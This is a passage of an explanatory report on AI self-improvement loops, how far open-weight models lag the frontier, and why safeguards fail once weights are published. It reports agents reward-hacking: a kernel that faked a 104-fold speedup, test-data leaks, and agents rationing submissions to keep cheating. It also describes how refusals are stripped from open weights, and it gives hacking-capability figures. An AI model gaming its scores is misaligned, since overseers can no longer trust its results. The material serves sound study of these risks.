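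Weco also tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents, which would make the gains accelerate. It put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and compared these with three runs led by the human-built agent. The average final grade was 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent reached that level in about 20 steps and the human-built one in about 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say more runs would be prohibitively expensive, so a hobbyist could not afford to settle the question. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) likewise finds that systems can sometimes improve how they produce later updates, but that no study has established self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

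### Cheating on the score

A loop that keeps any change that raises a score will also keep changes that raise it without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, and *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes it as a central failure mode of such systems.

The tricks can be hard to spot. In Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), an agent wrote a kernel (a small program for a graphics card) that seemed to run about 104 times faster than the standard code. The kernel was reading garbage data, but it passed Wafer's checks until the team added a determinism check, which tests whether the same input always gives the same output.

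Weco also measured cheating with kernels. Its agents optimised each kernel's speed in isolation, and the researchers then put the kernel into a real training program. They counted a case as cheating if the kernel crashed there or lost more than half of its apparent speedup. The starting agent cheated in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the final agent in 12 (32%) and the human-built agent in 15 (39%). The final agent's lead over the human-built one is only three cases, so it is less convincing than the drop of nine cases during the run. Noqta, a website that covered the project, gives rates of 63%, 34% and 42%, which follow the same pattern.

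The reason the rate fell is less clear. Noqta credits defences that the loop built, including one that removes statistical outliers. Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule, which is meant to guard against lucky high scores, on their held-out runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. Private grading may have done more to lower the rate, because a harness that encouraged overfitting to the public score would have got a lower grade. The loop also found a scoring program that crashed on every test case if one failed, and repaired the fault without exploiting it.

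The design of the code matters as well. In another Weco experiment, on fraud detection, agents wrote a single function that received both the training data and the test data. AI Engineer (2026) reports that across 18 runs, the best code contained 13 cases of information leaking from the test data. When the researchers split the function so that the agent's code couldn't learn from the test data, there were no leaks.

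Anthropic had less success limiting its agents in the supervision experiment described earlier. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which made the cheating worse. Anthropic found that a cap on submissions helped only when it was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions and went back to cheating in the same ways.

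Home loops usually have weaker protection than these. In autoresearch, the agent sees the score used to decide whether to keep a change, and the scoring code is in a file the agent is instructed not to edit. Knight let Claude skip the usual permission checks, so little besides that instruction protected the score. Someone running a loop at home should therefore test the final model on data the agent has never had access to.

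Many research goals have no good automatic score. Karpathy expects AI to improve more slowly on work that is hard to measure. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he said, according to The Decoder.

### Why a rented model doesn't count

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. In most of these experiments, the AI that does the research improves something other than itself.

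| Loop | AI that did the research | What improved | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch (Karpathy) | A coding agent such as Claude or OpenAI's Codex | A small language model | A fixed formula that Karpathy chose |
| Paper finder (Knight) | Claude | A custom model for one task | Another AI model |
| AIDE² (Srikanth and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7, with Gemini 3 Flash doing the test tasks | The code around the model | Private test data that Weco chose |

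The 700 autoresearch experiments improved the small model but left Claude, which did the research, unchanged. The small model can't replace Claude, because a model at the level of GPT-2 can't do research on training code, so each round relies on the same Claude model. AIDE² comes closer to self-improvement because an improved harness can direct the next round, but the models inside it belong to Anthropic and Google.

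Renting also leaves the loop under someone else's control. Knight's DGX trained the small model, but the reasoning ran on the servers of a company that can refuse requests, raise the price or close the account. Knight points out that Anthropic blocked certain requests to Claude Fable 5, which exposed the risk of depending on one frontier model.

Autoresearch doesn't require a closed model, and Karpathy invites people to use "whatever you want" as the agent. Someone with a downloaded model could run the whole loop privately, although it would still improve only the small model.

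*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to self-improvement with a downloadable model. It uses Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights. The model designs workflows in which copies of itself take different roles, runs them, judges the results and keeps the best designs. It then trains on records of this work, and the improved model starts the next cycle. After two cycles, its performance per output token on four open-ended benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high.

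Here the model doing the research is also the model being improved. But performance per token can rise because answers get shorter, not only because they get better, and two cycles are too few to show whether the gains would grow or fade. Compressed to 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming card. At the 16-bit precision used for training, the weights alone need 54 gigabytes, so the owner of one card would have to rent a larger machine or train only a small add-on to the weights.

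### Pooling machines over the internet

People whose computers are too small to train a model alone could train one together. In the simplest method, every machine holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. After each step, the machines exchange the weight changes they have computed, average them, and continue from the same updated weights.

The exchange is the bottleneck. If *N* is the number of weights, each exchange takes roughly

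time = 2 × *N* × bits per weight ÷ connection speed

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long it would take to train DeepSeek v3, which has 671 billion weights, over home internet connections. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second and 32 bits per weight, one exchange of data between computers takes about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take around 5,000 years.

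Researchers have found several ways to send less data between machines. With DiLoCo, each machine takes up to 500 training steps alone before it exchanges anything, with only a small loss in quality. Machines can also round off their changes to 4 or 8 bits, or send only the largest ones. The company Pluralis splits the model between machines, so that no single card has to hold all of it. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that Prime Intellect trained across the internet, used DiLoCo and 8-bit rounding. Its machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging changes.

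These savings waste more computing power as more machines join. Going from one group of machines to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Extending that trend, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model. Ten thousand RTX 5090s could do about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations in 100 days, but this would be equivalent to only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in a single data centre.

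The largest pooled runs up to the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ calculations, which would take one gaming card 24 to 240 years. The largest known frontier run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI, or more than 800 times the top of the pooled range. INTELLECT-1 performed about as well as a conventionally trained model with 1.5 billion weights. At the end of 2025, the company Covenant AI was training a larger model, with 72 billion weights, on a network with about one three-hundredth of the computing power of a leading data centre.

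Pooled training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that if both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years, but it doubts that volunteers can supply enough hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 but far short of Grok 4. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach about 3 × 10²⁷. A paid network is therefore a more plausible route to the frontier than a volunteer one.

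Some of the larger demonstrations don't involve home computers. *Import AI 418* (Clark, 2025) describes DiLoCoX, a method for training a 107-billion-weight model over connections of 1 gigabit a second, about 17 times the typical home upload speed. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) published a version of DiLoCo that can use idle chips in different places for one training job. Vucense reports that Google tested it on a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

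Reinforcement learning suits home connections better. Much of the work is the model attempting problems, which separate machines can do without constantly exchanging weights. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines this way to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a system where Macs on home internet make the attempts and one data-centre card does the training. A full copy of the updated model is 9 gigabytes and takes about ten minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. By then the next version is ready, so Pluralis sends the Macs only what has changed.

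An improvement loop could be even easier to split among many people. Thousands of volunteers could each test a different change to a small model and send back a few lines of code and a score, so a slow connection would hardly matter. They would have to verify one another's results, and they would still need larger runs to learn which changes work at scale. Companies can buy the computing power for the same kind of parallel search. Recursive, a startup working on self-improving AI, has signed a $410 million agreement with Amazon to run many such loops at once.

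## How fast frontier ability reaches private machines

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach a given level of ability some time after frontier models do. Recent estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months. Home users wait longer because the best open-weight models are far too large for a home computer.

### How researchers measure the lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since January 2023, open-weight models had taken an average of 3.5 months to match the best model's score, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in scores at any given time was 7 points. The delay varied a great deal. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model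 on the index until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag again with a different method. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, since four months lies well inside the earlier interval.

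The phrase "not significantly better" has a large effect on the result. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark data many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. A rough check gives a similar answer. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a gap of 8 points equals about seven months of progress. Open models will therefore probably take longer than four months to match today's best closed one.

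The choice of tests matters even more. Developers can train their models on tasks that resemble a public benchmark, which is harder to do when the questions are secret. One 2026 analysis compared open and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long open models took to reach each one after a closed model first had. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

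Some of that difference may come from how researchers run private tests. To keep the questions secret, they often use an outside company to run the open model, and a faulty setup there can lower its score. OpenAI also had access to material from one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised its models' scores. But the analysis found that on both kinds of test, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has been longer since.

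Estimates also disagree partly because they measure the lag at different times. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with that of the first public closed model to score at least as high. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. By 3 December no open model had overtaken Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag falls when a strong open model appears, then grows by a day each day until the next one. A release-day figure therefore measures the lag near its lowest point, while Epoch AI's daily average also counts the days between releases.

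All of these estimates count from the release of a closed model, although its developer may have been using it for months by then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, 114 days passed before it released Claude Fable. A similar delay for Fable 5.1 would lengthen Kimi's lag from 64 days to almost six months, less whatever time Moonshot spent preparing its own release. The longer figure is more relevant to self-improvement, because a laboratory can use a model for research as soon as it works.

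Researchers also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three eras, in which the leading models first grew larger, then learned to reason at length, and then worked as agents. They find that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. DeepSeek needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Moonshot needed 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5. But three eras are very few data points, and the leading closed developers kept improving their models. They also released new ones every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 213 in the first, so the first model of an era may now be a smaller step to match.

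Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also suggests the lag is shrinking. Using METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, it estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. It also estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, calls this a simplified calculation.

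The difference may be larger in everyday use than on any of these tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. The lag also depends on the skill. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the lag in hacking was six to seven months in October 2026.

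### What fits on a home computer

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Even compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, it is a very large file:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The weights alone would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 gaming cards, which have 32 gigabytes each. Together the cards would cost about $88,000 at their launch price. A model with 40 billion weights needs only about 20 gigabytes and fits on one card.

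The card also needs memory for more than the weights. Epoch AI allows about 6.6 gibibytes (a unit slightly larger than a gigabyte) for the model's record of the text it is working on and another 2 for the software. It also uses a more realistic 0.54 bytes per weight. On those assumptions, 40 billion weights is close to the limit for this card. The record grows with the length of the text, and an answer of 20,000 tokens, which is common for models that reason at length, would need about 15 gibibytes, leaving room for only about 25 billion weights. An owner can move part of a larger model into the computer's ordinary memory or compress it further, but the answers will be slower or worse.

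In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best models of this size were behind the frontier. It compared their score trends on four measures with those of the best models of any size.

| Measure | Average lag for one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
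| LM Arena (votes by users comparing answers) | 12.4 months |

So a card costing less than $2,500 could run a model that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, which would make the lag in real use somewhat longer. The table is consistent with this, since the longest lag is on the only measure without a fixed list of questions. The other three measures overlap, because the combined index included both MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond.

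Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work in this area up to October 2026, includes no newer estimate for gaming cards. The closest substitute is Mozilla's comparison from September 2026, which uses a newer version of the Artificial Analysis index. The best open model of any size was three points behind the best closed model. The best open model that fits on a single server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23. By that measure, limited memory adds much more to a home user's gap than being restricted to open models does. Mozilla doesn't specify the processor, and a data-centre card has more memory than a gaming card, so the gap at home could be wider than 23 points.

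A forecast by the engineer Ahmad Osman also suggests a longer wait than Epoch AI found. In a 2026 talk, Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 gaming card would be able to run a newer, smaller model that matches GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model too large to fit on the card. AI Engineer reports that Osman considers the estimate conservative. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and according to Cloutier and colleagues, GLM-5.2 passed it six months later. If Osman is right, a gaming card will reach GPT-5.2's level about two years after the frontier did.

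These figures apply to people who own their hardware. Someone who rents a server can run much larger open-weight models and still choose which version to use and how to modify it, although the server's owner could end the rental.

### How followers catch up

The companies that publish open-weight models have much less computing power than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how such companies can stay within a few months of the frontier. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation).

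Epoch AI doubts that inventing new methods helps followers more than leaders, because leading companies can hire from the same pool of researchers at higher pay, test more ideas, and read what the followers publish. Still, a shortage of computing power pushes companies to be inventive, and DeepSeek has developed several widely admired ways to use less of it.

Copying an advance is easier than inventing it because the follower already knows it can be done. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team had little public information about how DeepMind had trained it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

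A follower that learned every detail of a new model on the day of its release might still need about three months to train its own. In practice, it also has to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't saved them the cost of research.

Distillation transfers some of the results of that research directly, and is one way frontier ability gets onto a gaming card. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, though it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family that it had trained on R1's answers.

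| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion weights | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% |

At 4 bits per weight, the 32-billion-parameter version takes up about 17 gigabytes, so within days of R1's release a gaming card could run a model that scored about nine-tenths as high as R1. The smallest version scored less than half as high. Broad knowledge is especially hard to fit into a small model, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

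Falling prices also help. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model at GPT-4's level fell 60-fold in 45 months, which is only about threefold a year. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices by between 2.3 and 4.6 times.

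Only some of the causes of falling AI prices help people who run models on their own computers. Competition between companies and better data-centre chips make a rented model cheaper but no easier to run on an old graphics card. A model that needs fewer calculations or less memory for the same result helps both renters and home users. Cheap access to strong models also lowers the cost of distillation, because whoever trains the new model has to buy the stronger model's answers.

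### How much distillation accounts for

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. These documents describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Developers can distil R1 with about 4 billion tokens, but MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, according to Epoch AI.

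In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through means such as distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. They think distillation deserves particular attention because its influence is plausibly significant and it would be relatively easy to restrict. If the leaders slowed down, a follower that relied on its own research would keep closing the gap, while one that relied on the leaders' outputs would soon have little left to learn from them.

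The newsletter Interconnects argues instead that distillation from American models contributed at most relatively little to Kimi K3. It attributes the model to Moonshot's skill in scaling up known methods. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that distillation helps Chinese companies get good benchmark scores, but that changes such as new regulation would not decide the balance between open and closed models.

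Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power a trailing developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model trained with a process that included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth of the training tokens, but other parts of the process account for some of that gain. Distillation can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning.

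Epoch AI's estimates for individual models allow a rough check. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls sixfold a year, ordinary progress over that period accounts for a factor of about 2.3. The remaining factor of almost five reflects some mix of distillation, Moonshot's own ideas and errors in the estimates. The errors could be large, because the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

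The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A several-fold saving greatly helps a company with a tenth of its rival's computing power, but even a company that trains on Claude's answers still has to train a model with trillions of weights. Without distillation the lag would probably be longer, perhaps by several months, but open models would be unlikely to stop advancing.

### If a leading company closed the loop

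So far the lag has remained a matter of months, even though the leaders have far more computing power. Interconnects finds this surprising and expects closed models to pull clearly ahead, partly because their developers can learn from how paying customers use agents at work. Self-improvement could widen the gap more. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from AI-assisted research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected them to grow and widen the gap within a few years. Only months later, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

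Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 15 index points a year, close to the recent rate, and the leader is 5 points ahead. The follower is then four months behind. Suppose the leader's AI then begins to improve itself, raising the leader's gain to 45 points a year, while the follower still gains 15.

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points | 4 months |
| 4 | 15 points | 4 months |
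| 12 | 35 points | about 9 months |
| 24 | 65 points | about 17 months |

After a year the gap has grown from 5 points to 35. The leader gains 45 points a year, so it covered those 35 points in 35 ÷ 45 = 0.78 of a year, which puts the follower about nine months behind. Some of the private tests already show a lag that long, but 35 points is slightly more than the industry's entire gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which took three years.

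The lag is also slow to reflect the change. For the first four months, the follower is still catching up with what the leader did before it sped up, so the lag stays the same while the gap triples. The change can be detected earlier from the scores themselves. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but this works only if the leader releases its models or publishes their scores.

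But the follower would probably speed up too. If it could buy access to the leader's new models, it could distil them or use them as researchers, as Weco's improvement loop used Claude. Staff would change jobs, and other companies would know where to look once they heard that a method worked. If the follower managed to copy everything four months later, however fast the leader moved, the gap would settle at 15 points (45 × 4 ÷ 12), which is three times the original gap but much less than 35.

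Each of these leaks could narrow. The leader could keep its best models for its own research or sell them only to selected customers, which would cut off distillation. If AI agents worked out most of the new methods, fewer people might understand them well enough to take them to another company. Followers would also need computing power to use what they learned, and a training run would still take months. Assuming that followers copy the leader's advances after a fixed delay is optimistic if the leader is secretive, but if it sells its best models to the public, it is too pessimistic to assume that followers will progress no faster than before.

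Companies could also stop releasing open models for commercial reasons. Meta championed open release in 2024 but had moved towards closed models by 2026, while the Chinese company Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. Interconnects expects Chinese developers of open models to run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and expects this to affect their models three to nine months later. If the strongest of these developers stopped publishing weights, frontier ability would take longer to reach private machines, even if their research kept pace.

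Private machines would keep improving even if the gap widened. In the example, the follower passes the leader's starting level after four months, however far the leader has advanced by then. If the follower publishes its weights, anyone with a large enough computer gets that ability at that point, and people with a single gaming card get it once someone fits it into a smaller model.

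## What a developer can no longer do once weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and it loses most of the control it would have if it hosted the model. Any safeguard that remains has to be in the weights. The most durable safeguards stop a model from learning a skill, but they would be hard to apply to AI research.

### Safeguards that depend on running the service

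A company that hosts a closed model handles every request itself, so it can filter requests and answers, look for signs of misuse, check who its customers are and ban some of them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why these measures fail after release. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, but users can easily switch them off.

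| Safeguard | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company can look for patterns of misuse | The developer can't see what happens on other people's machines |
| Filters | Software blocks dangerous requests and answers | Users can run the model without them |
| Account bans | The company can refuse to serve someone | Nobody needs an account |
| Later fixes | The company can correct the model for everyone | The developer can publish a new version, but old copies still work |
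| Withdrawal | The company can shut the model down | The developer can only stop offering its own copy |
| Trained refusals | The model declines some requests | Anyone with the weights can remove them |
| Leaving material out of training | The model learns less about the subject | The gap remains until someone retrains the model |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

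Companies that host open-weight models for others keep some of these powers. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so most users will run it on someone else's servers, whose owner can filter requests and close accounts. But if one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another, or rent machines and run the model without filters.

The developer's last chance to act is therefore before it releases the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses. Moonshot had an opportunity to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it offered through its own service for about 11 days before releasing the weights.

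A model's refusals remain in its weights after release, but they offer little protection. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with little skill or money, and most people don't need to because others have already done it. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel count thousands of altered models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident.

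### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Users can alter an open-weight model, so a developer learns little about the harm it could do by testing the published version. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. Under controlled conditions, its staff trained the model to carry out malicious tasks and measured how capable it became.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports how several models scored on questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved in dangerous biology. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, OpenAI's best closed model in the comparison. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about as well. The best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

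Accounts differ on what OpenAI concluded about the risks of releasing gpt-oss. Petropoulos and colleagues report that OpenAI found it no more dangerous than existing models, while Zhang reports that OpenAI found its release could add new biological capabilities. Both could be right if the addition was small. Petropoulos and colleagues object to the comparison with existing models because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

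Tests like these can also go out of date, because people will use the published weights with tools that did not exist when the developer tested the model. Weco's improved harness, described earlier, raised the scores of a cheap model without changing its weights, and someone could do the same for an open-weight model years after its release. The machine learning professor David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

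### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can search the training data for documents on a dangerous subject, remove them and train the model on the rest. Someone who then strips out the model's refusals should get much less information about that subject from it.

According to Casper and colleagues, filtering training data works best when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Several teams have greatly reduced what models know about dangerous biology. One team's filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But OpenAI's researchers found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers seldom publish how much they filtered, so it's hard to tell why only some attempts work.

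Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured what filtering does as models grow. They first trained an ordinary model on everything. They then compared each filtered model with it by calculating

compute ratio = compute the ordinary model needed to do as well as the filtered one ÷ compute the ordinary model used in total

Here "doing well" means predicting unseen text on a subject. A ratio of 1 means filtering had no effect, and a ratio of 0.6 means the filtered model does as well as the ordinary one did 60% of the way through training. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, the ratio for removed subjects fell as model size increased, while the ratio for everything else stayed near 1. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, and that larger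 models learn more about specific subjects.

The larger filtered models were also harder to restore by retraining, but the retraining used only about half a million tokens at every size. By the rule of thumb given earlier, running that text once through the 5-billion-weight model in training takes 1.5 × 10¹⁶ calculations, or about three minutes on a gaming card with enough memory. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the missing knowledge.

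Filtering documents out of a model's training data also can't stop users from supplying them in a prompt. The model can still use them there, and some open-weight models now accept very long texts.

### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied this method to one of the most capable open-weight models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

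Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar one trained without the filtering. Each model had three attempts to produce a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered model succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released model on 81%. The previous model had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

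Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that further training had added to the score. Some of the remaining gain may come from security material that the filter missed. Much of it probably comes from general coding ability, because a model that can understand a large program and test changes to it already has many of the skills needed to attack one.

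Moonshot AI also started filtering too late to remove what Kimi K3 had already learned. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with more training after the main run.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier, though it never promised a harmless model. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that the released model refused none of the hacking tasks set by AISI, a British government institute, and did about as well as one of Anthropic's restricted models from June.

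### Training that resists alteration

Developers can also try to make a finished model keep refusing after someone tampers with it, or to erase a dangerous skill, which researchers call unlearning. No method can make the blocked or erased abilities impossible to recover, because someone with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. The practical aim is to make recovery expensive without ruining the model for everyone else.

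Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested a range of these methods at the AI company Reflection. None met all three of their goals: removing a skill, withstanding attempts to restore it, and leaving related skills intact. The experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion weights, and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as facts about films and the programming language Perl.

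In one experiment, Proud and Fram hardened models' refusals against one kind of tampering. The hardened models still refused at least 89% of the time after that tampering, whereas ordinarily trained models stopped refusing altogether. But a different kind of tampering removed most of the refusals from the hardened models too, even at the lowest dose measured. A developer has to choose its defences before release, and an attacker can then try as many approaches as they like.

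Erasing knowledge was no more reliable. After one set of edits, models often failed to rank the right place name first when completing a sentence about geography. When Proud and Fram instead scored each possible answer with a yes-or-no question, the same models picked the right one for every fact tested. A developer who used only the first test would have thought much of the knowledge was gone.

Proud and Fram also tried to make a model worse at the programming language Perl without harming its Python or Bash. Small edits to a single layer did this in all five runs, but retraining on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability each time. Edits to all 36 layers were hard to control. In one run, the model went from solving 45% of Perl problems to 11% in six training steps. In another set of five runs, its Bash suffered too much before its Perl had fallen far enough, even though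 the training was also meant to preserve Bash.

Developers usually publish weights at lower precision than they use in training, and the rounding can wipe out very small edits, so the developer has to test the exact file it plans to publish.

### Removable modules

Roland and colleagues tested a method for separating a subject from the rest of the model during training. They add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of an ordinary network. When the training text is about virology, for example, the virology module is switched on and always learns from it, while the shared part of the network learns from only some of it. Much of the model's knowledge of virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete before publishing the weights.

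A model with 800 million weights had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting modules removed abilities about as well as filtering the training data did, and light retraining reversed the effect much less than it reversed the effect of an unlearning method. Deletion also required less training, because a single run produced five versions of the model with different abilities, while filtering would have needed five runs.

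That saving is most useful to a company that wants a full version for customers it has checked and a reduced one for the public. A developer that only publishes weights needs a single version, and could filter the data at about the same cost.

Modules have a clearer advantage when the developer can't identify all the sensitive text. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their training data. The compute ratio for removed subjects was then 0.60 with modules but 0.85 with filtering, which means the filtered models had lost very little. Roland and colleagues think a module that has specialised in a subject also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found a similar advantage when they used imperfect labels to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

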